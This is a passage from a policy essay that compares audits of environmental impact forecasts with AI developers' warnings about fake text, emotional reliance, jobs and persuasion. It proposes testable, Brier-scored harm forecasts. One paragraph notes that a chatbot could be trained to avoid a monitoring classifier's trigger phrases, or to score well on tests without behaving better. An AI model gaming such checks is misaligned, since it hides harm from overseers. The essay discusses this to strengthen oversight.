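| The same, after dropping forecasts that were vague, obvious or not yet due, and cases with no impact forecast or found | 69 of 154 | 45% |
| The outcome was close, or the forecast was in one of the groups dropped above | 154 of 239 | 64% |
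| Anything except a plain contradiction or a harm that the agency missed or badly understated | 219 of 239 | 92% |

The 92 per cent figure can fairly be quoted on whether agencies' predictions were proved wrong, but the 29 per cent figure is more useful to anyone relying on the predictions in planning, since a vague forecast gives a planner little to work with. Culhane called the forecasts "not inaccurate" and explained that the double negative was deliberate.

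Measured accuracy also depends on which predictions are tested. Buckley tested only those that stated a quantity and concerned an important impact, which are harder to get right than a prediction that a new road will displace the people living in its path. In Culhane's study, impacts averaged 2.80 on a scale from 1 to 4, but controversial ones averaged only 2.29. Promises to reduce harm did best, at 3.28, partly because an agency can keep a promise by doing the work. An audit that included many promises and few controversial impacts would therefore make predictions look more accurate than they are overall.

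Gerrard's view is well supported if it means that agencies usually foresaw the kinds of impact their projects would have. Both the American and the British audits found very few unforeseen impacts. The evidence that agencies accurately predicted the size of impacts is much weaker, and disputes over dams and mines are often about size.

### Why so many predictions cannot be tested

Wood and his co-authors gave three main reasons for the 377 predictions they could not audit: missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing.

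Culhane's team measured vagueness by counting the weaknesses in each forecast, such as having no unit of measurement or not making clear whether something would rise or fall. The average forecast had 2.4 weaknesses, and only 14 per cent had none. Agencies stated how significant an impact would be in about a quarter of their forecasts, and when they did, they were seven times as likely to call it insignificant as significant. They hedged 29 per cent of forecasts with words such as "may" or "could". OpenAI's warning about GPT-4 and jobs was similarly vague.

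Even a clearly worded prediction cannot be checked if nobody has kept records. Culhane's team found adequate figures for only 53 per cent of the impacts it studied, and it obtained just nine sets of numbers for biological impacts. Although ecology is one of the main subjects of an environmental assessment, the agencies often did not know how their own projects had affected plants and animals, so they could neither correct the damage nor improve their next forecast.

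Reliable data are hard to find even for projects with large budgets and simple measures, such as traffic counts. Nicolaisen (2012), in *Forecasts*, compared predicted with actual traffic on new roads and railways, mostly in Scandinavia and Britain. He found reliable data "incredibly difficult to come by" and needed help from dozens of officials in four countries. He also found that planners tended to play down or ignore uncertainty in the documents they gave to politicians, which made the forecasts look more dependable than they were. Errors in traffic forecasts also affect environmental assessments, because planners use the same figures to predict noise and exhaust fumes.

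An audit can come too early or too late to check a prediction. If a quarry company promises that woodland will cover the site in forty years, an auditor who visits after ten can say little. Years after construction, an auditor may find that nobody measured the dust and noise while it was going on. Forecasts of rare accidents are especially hard to audit because most of the accidents never happen. To audit four such forecasts, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee had to pick projects where something had already gone wrong.

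Even with good records, it may be hard to tell what a project caused. Peter Duinker, a Canadian forestry researcher, defined an impact as the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. Once the project exists, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. At the school in St Paul, enrolment stopped falling in 1978, before the first residents had moved into the new apartments, and the early buildings housed either older people or tenants with few children. Someone looking only at the enrolment figures might still attribute the change to the apartments.

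### Whether a wrong number is better than a safe phrase

Duinker argued in the same 1987 volume that a forecast is better "quantitative and wrong" than qualitative and untestable. His example was logging in New Brunswick. Deer there were thought to need mature spruce and fir for winter shelter, so the province required timber companies to keep 60 to 70 per cent of the trees in the deer's wintering areas and limited each cut to 10 hectares. The companies could calculate what these rules cost them. But neither they nor the province forecast deer numbers under different logging plans, so nobody could tell whether the rules helped the deer. A numerical forecast that proved wrong would at least have revealed an error in someone's understanding of the forest.

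Culhane disagreed. He conceded that the sentence about the St Paul schools was maddening for an auditor but thought it sensible in context, because a school that had lost half its pupils obviously had room for a few more. In his view, Congress created impact statements to make agencies think about consequences and expose their plans to scrutiny, not to supply researchers with tidy data.

He has a point about the school, because no plausible estimate of the number of new children would have changed the decision. Duinker's argument is stronger for the deer, where the rules cost money every year and nobody had estimated the quantity that their benefit depended on. A number is worth estimating when a different number would lead to a different decision, or when the same kind of decision will come up again and people could learn from the estimate's error.

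### Whether errors lean towards understating harm

Developers and agencies that want a project approved have a reason to understate its harm, but the general audits offer only mixed evidence that they do. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an overview from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes both overprediction and underprediction as common. In Culhane's sample, 25 impacts were smaller than forecast and 10 were larger. Some of the 25 were benefits rather than harms, but the pattern was similar for physical and biological impacts alone, with eight smaller and two larger. However, agencies also missed one harm and badly understated four. These numbers are too small to show a bias in either direction.

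Buckley's results are more concerning. When an impact proved worse than predicted, the average accuracy was 33 per cent, meaning the impact was about three times as large as forecast. When it proved as severe as predicted or less so, the average was 53 per cent. Given the overall average of 44 per cent, somewhat under half of the impacts must have been worse than predicted. Companies therefore did not understate harm more often than they overstated it, but their errors were larger when they understated it. Part of that gap arises because any perfect prediction counts towards the "as severe or less" group and raises its average.

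Audits of one industry give clearer evidence of optimism. Earthworks' *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements* compares predicted and actual water quality at American hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper. James Kuipers, Ann Maest and their colleagues studied 25 mines in detail. Before the mines opened, every impact statement predicted that the water would meet legal standards once safeguards were in place. At 19 of the 25, mining later caused pollution above those standards. Earthworks campaigns against damage from mining, and the sample was not random, so the rate for all mines may differ. The unanimous predictions still suggest a bias towards optimism, because a company that forecast illegal pollution would have struggled to get a permit.

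Optimism also affects forecasts of benefits, which officials weigh against the harm. Even an accurate forecast of environmental damage can support a bad decision if the benefits are overestimated. Three coal mines in British Columbia produced only 59 per cent of the jobs and 34 per cent of the tax revenue forecast. The Corps of Engineers justified deepening the channel near Boston by predicting that larger tankers would use it and reduce shipping costs. Instead, the number of large ships fell, because the power station that had been their main customer closed at about the time the work finished.

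Forecasts can err mostly in one direction without the forecasters being biased. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, economists at Resources for the Future, compared official estimates of the cost of 28 regulations with later assessments. They generally treated an estimate as accurate if it was within 25 per cent of the later figure. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 regulations and underestimated that of only three, largely because they had overestimated how much the rules would change. Some firms did not comply, or there was less pollution to remove than expected. In those cases, officials had probably overestimated the benefits as well. For rules from the two main federal agencies in the sample, officials had underestimated the cost per unit, such as each tonne of pollution removed, about as often as they had overestimated it. The totals are therefore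 weak evidence that officials trusted industry's complaints too readily.

A forecast of jobs lost to AI could go wrong in the same way. A developer might correctly estimate how many staff each customer would replace but greatly overestimate how many companies would become customers.

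## How AI developers' warnings about society have turned out

Some AI developers' warnings are now old enough to check the way Culhane and Wood checked impact statements. Readers can still look up the wording and date of four of them, which concern fake text, emotional dependence, office jobs and persuasion. These four are among the best-known warnings, not a random sample, so the share that came true can't be used to estimate how often developers are right.

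### GPT-2 and fake text

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue an opening sentence for a page or more of mostly coherent English, and said it would not release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company could "imagine the application of these models for malicious purposes" and names four: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI gave researchers only a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size.

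OpenAI's list of possible misuses was consistent with any outcome, because a company can imagine a use that nobody ever takes up. The decision to withhold the model was more informative, since a company that thought the danger trivial would have been unlikely to withhold it. But OpenAI did not say how many scams or fake articles would have justified the decision, or when they would appear. It set a time only for discussing the strategy publicly again, which it promised to do in six months and did in August.

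OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. With the last release, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but their work did not show that any had tried.

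Nine months with little sign of misuse are weak evidence that the warning was wrong. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and its detector missed about one in twenty of the full model's texts. For most of that time, a fraudster could download only the smaller versions. Delaying the full model may also have prevented some harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay, as Duinker pointed out about environmental impacts. The delay probably did not prevent much, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies.

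The warning cannot be checked as a forecast about GPT-2, but it was right about the kinds of misuse to expect from language models in general. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its later models to write posts and articles, although it did not think the models had meaningfully increased the operations' audience. OpenAI had anticipated this order of events in its November 2019 post, which said that misuse would become more likely if the models' text became more reliable and coherent.

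### GPT-4o and emotional reliance

In 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could talk aloud with users. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company reported that some testers had used language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign, but it also wrote that "users might form social relationships with the AI, reducing their need for human interaction". It said this could benefit lonely people but might affect healthy relationships, and that it intended to study the subject further.

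A result in either direction would fit this passage, because OpenAI did not say what share of users might be affected, over what period or how severely. It also mentioned neither delusions nor suicide. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had already listed overreliance on human-like chatbots as an "anticipated risk" whose likelihood needed further analysis. Three years later, OpenAI added an observation from testing but still gave no likelihood.

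Some numbers came in October 2025. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of distress:

- 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT;
- 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent;
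- 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The groups overlap and the percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of heightened attachment, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

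OpenAI's estimates do not show how much distress ChatGPT caused. Any population of that size includes people who are suicidal or psychotic, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot. As the company warned, small detection errors can also change the estimates substantially. Suppose that 0.10 per cent of users were over-attached, and that the detection system caught 80 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.15 per cent of all users, and almost half of those would be false alarms.

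The same post contains better evidence about GPT-4o itself. Clinicians compared GPT-4o's answers with those of an updated GPT-5 in 507 difficult conversations that involved emotional reliance, and the newer model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI had picked hard cases, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Across the company's reviews of this kind, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The comparison still suggests that part of the problem was the model's behaviour, which OpenAI could change.

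Some users were certainly attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests when OpenAI withdrew the model, describes people who felt they had lost a friend. One insisted that their companion, Rui, could not exist in any other model. People who protest online are not typical users, so the study is evidence of how strong such attachments can be but not of how common they are.

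The most serious claims are in lawsuits. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported seven suits that blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. In a later suit, covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These are allegations, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement while the facts emerge in court.

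OpenAI was right that some users would form relationships with its model. Its remarks about the consequences can't be checked, because it didn't predict whether they would be harmful or beneficial overall. If the plaintiffs prove their claims, the passage will belong with the few cases in Culhane's sample where agencies mentioned an impact but badly understated it.

### Entry-level office jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview published on 28 May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in the next one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). This forecast was much more precise than OpenAI's warning about GPT-4 and jobs, which lacked a quantity, a population and a period. US unemployment was a little over 4 per cent at the time of the interview. In a labour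 force of about 170 million, a rise to 10 per cent would increase the number of people out of work from about 7 million to 17 million.

Because Amodei said "could", it is unclear what would prove the forecast wrong. Unemployment of 5 per cent throughout the period would count against him if he meant that this outcome was likely, but no result would if he meant only that it was possible. The claim about jobs is also hard to check because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so an auditor would have to choose which occupations and age groups to include.

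The deadline has not passed, since the one-to-five-year window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. In January 2026, Amodei repeated the jobs forecast in an essay and at the World Economic Forum in Davos, again giving it one to five years (Fortune, 2026). That version's window closes in January 2031. An auditor should hold Amodei to the original date, because a forecast whose window is renewed every year never reaches its deadline.

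Anthropic's message has changed since the first interview. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported in May that Amodei was changing his narrative about jobs. In July, Fortune (2026) described an essay in which Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune saw a sharp tension between the essay and Amodei's warnings, but both men could be right, because McCrory was describing the labour market up to mid-2026 and Amodei's window has more than three years left. It is therefore too early to judge the unemployment forecast. The forecast about entry-level jobs can't be checked until someone defines which jobs count as entry-level.

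### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2019 post on GPT-2 also warned that new technologies were reducing the cost of disinformation campaigns. Researchers at Cornell University then tested whether people believed the model's output. In one group, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, so the result does not reflect the model's output alone. The test did not measure whether the articles changed readers' minds.

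In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. He gave no date, but his prediction would be wrong if AI overtook people at most other work while remaining a mediocre persuader.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o the following year found no superhuman ability to persuade. The model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated this as just inside the "medium" level of risk. In voice tests with more than 3,800 people, a conversation with the AI shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as one with a person, and little of the effect remained a week later.

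These results do not count against Altman's claim, because he gave no date and tests of a 2024 model are weak evidence about its successors. His claim would be wrong if AI became superhuman at general intelligence before persuasion. If persuasion came first, whether he was right would still depend on how many years count as "well before". His remark about strange outcomes cannot be checked. The 2019 warning about disinformation cannot be checked as a forecast of harm either, because propaganda can become cheaper without changing anyone's vote.

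OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated persuasion on a public scale from low to critical, which outsiders could have used to track the risk. The company dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

### Impact statements for research papers

Companies or executives made the four warnings voluntarily. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every submitted paper to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society.

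Carolyn Ashurst and her colleagues found that researchers had struggled to write that year's impact statements. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, summarise the group's verdict on the statements' quality as "spotty at best". In 2021, Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed how specific a sample of the statements were and how they expressed uncertainty, and sorted the harms into areas such as bias, privacy, labour and the environment.

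OpenAI gave a more concrete warning in its paper on GPT-3, which the conference accepted in 2020. It listed "fraudulent academic essay writing" among the activities that better text generation could assist, which identified both a harm and a mechanism. The warning was right. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI-written essays became a familiar problem for teachers. But OpenAI did not estimate how many students would cheat or when, so a university could not have used the warning to decide how urgently to change its exams.

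NeurIPS relaxed the requirement after a year. In 2021, it replaced the separate section with a question about negative impacts in a longer checklist, to give authors more guidance and flexibility. Other large conferences, including those for computer vision and computational linguistics, followed NeurIPS with requirements of their own.

Many researchers were poorly placed to write impact statements. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 industry researchers and found four influences on how they approached the task: their relationship with product teams, a culture that prized speed and innovation, disagreements and misconceptions about what societal impact means, and too little practical support. Earlier studies of academics had found similar gaps in training and incentives. Someone who proves a theorem about optimisation may have no idea who will use it, and requiring a paragraph on its impact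 anyway encourages them to write something just to comply. A company about to release a chatbot knows much more about its customers, so the disappointing record at NeurIPS is weaker evidence against requiring forecasts from developers.

### What forecasters could predict a year ahead

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gives some evidence on whether anyone can forecast the effects of AI well enough for numbers to be useful, which a developer might doubt. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes how the website collected predictions about the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later compared their median forecasts with actual outcomes.

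| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Smaller figure as a share of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = a human expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 92% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 83% |
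| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 76% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 53% |
| Americans who called computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 31% |

The last column shows the accuracy of these forecasts by Buckley's measure. Accuracy averages 89 per cent for the five test scores and 42 per cent for the two real-world measures, close to the 44 per cent that Buckley found for environmental predictions. With only two real-world measures, that similarity does not mean much. The comparison also favours the tests, because most of their scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. But the gap remains when accuracy is calculated from the predicted change instead of the predicted level. It then averages about 80 per cent for the tests, compared with 44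 per cent for revenue and about 15 per cent for public concern.

Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to assume that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. On public concern, respondents may have expected others to share their worries. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

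Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse at predicting real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Researchers publish test scores with every new model, but there is no comparable series for most harms. If Epoch AI is right, developers could improve everyone's forecasts by regularly publishing figures such as the share of users who show signs of distress, measured the same way each time.

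The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four risks. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for autonomous behaviour, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which respondents had given only a 30 per cent chance. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training. Three outcomes are too few to judge how well calibrated the forecasts were.

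Two of the four questions became hard to resolve when OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The persuasion question, which had a median forecast of 40 per cent, never received an answer because OpenAI had removed the category. OpenAI had also replaced the weapons category with a narrower one for biological and chemical risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the weapons question ambiguous as well, but Epoch AI eventually counted it as a yes.

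## Writing and scoring a forecast of societal harm

Outsiders can rarely prove an AI company's claims about safety right or wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is because the claims are too high-level and imprecise to test cleanly. She writes that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that evidence could settle. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but she was writing in a personal capacity and only about the danger that people lose control of AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

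Cotra's remedy is more evidence rather than forecasts, with companies and outside investigators publishing enough of their data and methods for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. This would also help forecasters, because a rate that nobody has measured is very hard to forecast. But unlike a forecast, evidence about a model's behaviour today does not commit its developer to any view of how much harm will follow.

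Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves. This is a serious problem for forecasts of an unprecedented disaster, but it matters less for harms that occur every week, such as dependence on chatbots, because a developer has past figures to start from and will see the result within months. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that drew on feedback from more than 100 conference participants, describes forecasting AI's effects on society as very challenging and as one of the most central goals of risk assessment.

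### The parts of a testable forecast

A forecast needs eight parts before someone outside the company can check it.

| Part | What the forecaster states | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What to count, and in which unit | Readers cannot tell a thousand cases from a million |
| Population | The people or organisations to count it among | A sharp rise among teenagers disappears in an average for all users |
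| Baseline | The latest figure, measured in the same way | Readers do not know whether the forecast means a rise |
| Period | The first and last day | A harm that has not happened could always happen later |
| Probability | The chance, as a number | "May" fits every outcome |
| Assumed safeguards | The protections in force, and what happens to the forecast if they change | A new safeguard makes a sound warning look like a false alarm |
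| Resolution criterion | The data that will decide the result, and a rule for missing data | The developer can pick the most flattering figures afterwards |
| Resolver | The person or body that applies the criterion | The developer marks its own work |

Many warnings have some of these parts. Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, for example, had a quantity and a period but no probability or resolution criterion.

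The last two parts take the most work. A developer can choose a probability in an afternoon, but it may need weeks to agree with an outside body on which data to use, who may see them and what to do if they become unavailable. These terms are easiest to agree on before a release, when nobody yet knows which ones would favour the company.

### A worked example

The company, forecast and figures in this example are invented. A developer with 100 million weekly adult users plans to give its chatbot a more lifelike voice on 1 March 2027. The draft system card warns that "some users may become emotionally reliant" on it. The developer replaces that sentence with a forecast:

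> We see a 15 per cent chance that, within six months of release, the classifier will flag more than 0.2 per cent of weekly adult users for emotional reliance, averaged over a calendar month.

The classifier labels each conversation as showing signs of emotional reliance or not. A university holds the only approved version and will not alter it before September. In January, the classifier flagged 0.15 per cent of users. The forecast assumes that the developer keeps the safeguards it has on the day of release. Each month, university staff run the classifier inside the developer's systems on a random sample of a million users and take away only the totals. They announce the result by 30 September. Any month in which the developer denies them access counts as above the threshold.

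The new sentence gives two figures that the old one lacked: about 150,000 people a week already show signs of reliance, and the developer sees roughly a one in seven chance that the number will exceed 200,000. A mental-health charity could use these figures to decide whether to train more staff, and it could check in the autumn whether the number had passed 200,000.

Sample size matters because the threshold is close to the baseline. If the true rate were 0.2 per cent, the classifier would flag about 20 people in a sample of 10,000 users. Chance could easily make that 15, which would look like no change since January, or 25, which would look like a large rise. In a sample of a million, the classifier would flag about 2,000, and chance would usually change that number by fewer than 100.

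The university keeps the classifier fixed because if the developer replaced it in May and the rate dropped from 0.19 to 0.16 per cent, nobody could tell whether users had become less reliant or the new classifier was less sensitive. The classifier also stays outside the company because a developer with its own copy could, even by accident, train the chatbot to steer people away from the phrases that trigger it. Cotra raises this problem about tests of whether models behave as intended, where outsiders struggle to tell whether training made a model better or only taught it to do well on the test.

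A fixed classifier also becomes outdated. People may express attachment to a voice in ways that did not appear in the typed conversations used to train it. Clinicians could read some conversations at the start and end of the period to check whether its errors had changed, but missed cases are hard to find. If 0.15 per cent of users are reliant and the classifier misses a fifth of them, clinicians who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would find about three.

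The forecast does not show how far the rate might rise, since 0.21 per cent and 2 per cent would both pass the threshold. The developer could add a forecast for a higher threshold, such as a 2 per cent chance that the rate exceeds 0.5 per cent. The forecast also does not show how much harm reliance does. Some of the flagged users may be lonely people whom the chatbot helps, so the forecast covers a warning sign rather than the harm itself. To forecast the harm, the developer would need a separate measure, such as a regular survey of users' wellbeing.

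### Adding a safeguard to the forecast

The same invented developer is considering a limit that would end voice conversations after an hour. It therefore publishes another version of the forecast, in which the limit applies to every user from 1 March and the chance of passing the threshold is 6 per cent instead of 15. The difference of nine percentage points is the developer's estimate of how much the limit would reduce the risk. Readers can weigh that reduction against the inconvenience to users who like long conversations, and if the developer decides against the limit, a regulator can ask why.

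Only one of the two forecasts can be scored. If the developer introduces the limit, the 15 per cent forecast becomes void, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the limit. Unlike a dam builder, a software company could solve this problem by giving the limit to a randomly chosen half of its users for the first month and forecasting the difference between the halves. The other half would go without a possible protection, which is easier to defend if nobody yet knows whether the limit works.

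Unless developers choose at random when to use a safeguard, the results can make a helpful one look harmful. Suppose that, over many releases, developers wait for the first week's figures and introduce a limit only if these look alarming. After an alarming week, the chance of passing the threshold is 50 per cent without a limit and 30 per cent with one, so the limits prevent two in every five breaches that would otherwise occur. After a calm week, the chance is 5 per cent. An analyst would find that 30 per cent of the releases with a limit passed the threshold, compared with 5 per cent of those without, and might conclude that limits make people more dependent. A developer can avoid this problem by deciding on the safeguard before it sees any figures.

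### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way of scoring forecasts that state a probability. In its simplest form, the loss on each forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average loss, and lower is better. The invented developer would lose 0.0225 on its 15 per cent forecast if the rate stayed below the threshold and 0.7225 if it did not. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would average 0.25.

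Suppose a developer privately believes that a harm has a 30 per cent chance of happening. If it reports 30 per cent, it expects to lose 0.49 three times in ten and 0.09 seven times in ten:

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

If it reports a more comfortable 5 per cent, it expects to lose more:

0.3 × 0.9025 + 0.7 × 0.0025 = 0.2725

The same is true of any other dishonest number. For a developer that believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected loss is

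q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The developer cannot reduce the left-hand part by changing its report, because that part reflects how uncertain the event is. The right-hand part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if the developer reports what it believes.

Squaring the error is essential. If the loss were the unsquared distance between p and o, a developer that thought a harm 30 per cent likely would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 30 per cent and only 0.30 by reporting zero. Developers would therefore score better by reporting zero for any harm they thought less likely than not.

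The Brier score barely penalises errors about very small probabilities, so it suits common harms better than rare catastrophes. A developer that believes a disaster has a 1 per cent chance but reports zero worsens its expected score by only 0.0001. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. A developer could improve its average by adding dozens of near-certain forecasts, such as a 99 per cent chance that some users will complain about the new voice.

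Scorers can account for easy questions by comparing the developer's score with that of someone who answered the same questions. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible harms occur. A forecaster who gave every harm a 10 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.09, but her forecast would not show which harms to prepare for. A second forecaster gives 20 of the harms a 40 per cent chance, and eight of them occur; she gives the other 80 a 2.5 per cent chance, and two occur. She is just as well calibrated, but her score is 0.0675, which is a quarter lower and therefore better, because she separated the likely harms from the unlikely ones.

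Developers will also want to revise their forecasts. Song and colleagues sensibly recommend updating them as field tests and data on use come in, but the scorer then has to decide which version counts. A developer might forecast 15 per cent for five months and 95 per cent in the sixth, when the threshold was about to be passed. If only the final version counted, the developer's loss would be 0.0025. Averaging the loss over all six months gives about 0.60, which better reflects how little warning anyone received.

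### How long it takes to judge a record

Honest forecasts score better only on average. A developer that believes a harm has a 30 per cent chance of happening but reports 5 per cent will outscore an honest one whenever the harm doesn't happen, which is 70 per cent of the time for a single forecast. After 20 such independent forecasts, the dishonest developer would still have the better total score about 11 per cent of the time.

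The number of harms that occur is a similarly weak guide to the quality of a forecast. If a developer gives each of 20 independent events a 10 per cent chance, two should happen on average. But even if all the probabilities are right, four or more will happen about 13 per cent of the time. A journalist could correctly report that harm was twice as common as the company predicted, even though the excess might be due to chance.

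Four events out of 20 are still some evidence that the developer understated its risks. If the true chance of each event were 20 per cent, four or more would happen about 59 per cent of the time. Such a result is therefore more than four times as likely from a developer that reports half the true risk as from one that reports it accurately. A reader with no prior reason to trust or distrust the developer should become suspicious but not certain.

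With 100 forecasts, the same proportion would be very strong evidence. If every event had a 10 per cent chance, 20 or more would happen in only about one in 500 such sets of forecasts. But a developer that resolves five forecasts a year would need four years to reach 20 and twenty years to reach 100. By then it would have replaced its models many times, and probably also the people who made the first forecasts.

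These calculations assume that the events are independent, but harms from AI often will not be. If one popular voice feature raises emotional reliance, late-night use and complaints from parents, the forecasts for all three may fail because of that feature. Splitting the six-month forecast into six monthly ones would add little independent evidence, because a rate that is high in April will probably be high in May. Anyone judging a developer's record should count each group of related forecasts as little more than one forecast.

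A developer could build a track record faster by forecasting more things, including ones that are not harms. It could predict how many users will turn on a new safety setting, how many accounts it will close for fraud, or how its next model will score on an outside test. Accurate predictions of these would not prove that it can forecast dependence or job losses, and the AI Digest survey suggests that test scores are easier to forecast. But if a company often misjudged its own fraud figures, its other forecasts would deserve less trust.

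### Objections to scoring developers

Many harms have several causes, which can make it hard for a developer to forecast its own share, but it can often forecast the total instead. If every large developer forecast the number of US customer-service representatives two years from now, for example, the results would show which company understood the labour market best, without settling who caused any losses. A court would need more than that to award damages, but it would be enough for a labour ministry to decide whose warnings to act on. A developer that wants to isolate its own effect can introduce a feature to randomly chosen groups at different times, as with the one-hour limit.

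Safeguards cause more trouble, because the Brier score assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, and a developer can do so by changing its product. If a developer put the chance of a harm at 90 per cent and then prevented it, its loss would be 0.81, compared with 0.01 if the harm had occurred. The developer would get a worse score for doing what the public wants. The conditional forecast removes that penalty, since a new safeguard makes the forecast void.

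Voiding creates a loophole, though. A developer that saw the rate rising towards the threshold in July could make a trivial change, call it a safeguard and avoid a bad result. The forecast should therefore list in advance which changes would void it, and the resolver should publish the last reading before any such change. Readers would then have reason to question a company that had 12 of its 20 forecasts voided.

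A developer's control over the measure is harder to remove. The developer holds the conversations, decides what to log and can redesign the product so that old figures no longer mean much. It can also stop reporting a measure, as OpenAI did with its persuasion rating. An outside classifier solves part of this problem, and a rule that keeps old definitions in force until every forecast that uses them has a result would solve more. Yet the university in the example still relies on the developer for a random sample, much as a financial auditor relies on a client to produce all its accounts. Inspectors can check how the developer draws the sample, at some cost, but they cannot remove that reliance.

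A developer also has reasons to report a probability lower or higher than the one it believes. A low number reassures customers and regulators. A high one can protect the company from the charge that it gave no warning, or make its technology sound more powerful. The Brier score penalises both distortions, but the expected penalty for reporting 5 per cent instead of 30 is only 0.0625, which will not deter a developer unless customers, insurers or regulators act on the scores.

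Outside forecasters can reveal shading sooner. If a panel answered the same question before the developer published its number, a gap between the developer's 5 per cent and the panel's 40 would be public on the first day. The developer has better data and might be right, and it could explain what the panel had missed. Whatever the result, that explanation would give outsiders some of the evidence that Cotra wants.

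### The forecast that Europe already requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to forecast what their models will be able to do, but not the harm that follows. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory's framework must estimate when the company reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. A risk tier is a level of danger that the company defines mainly by a model's abilities. The framework must include a separate estimate for each systemic risk for which the company has set tiers.

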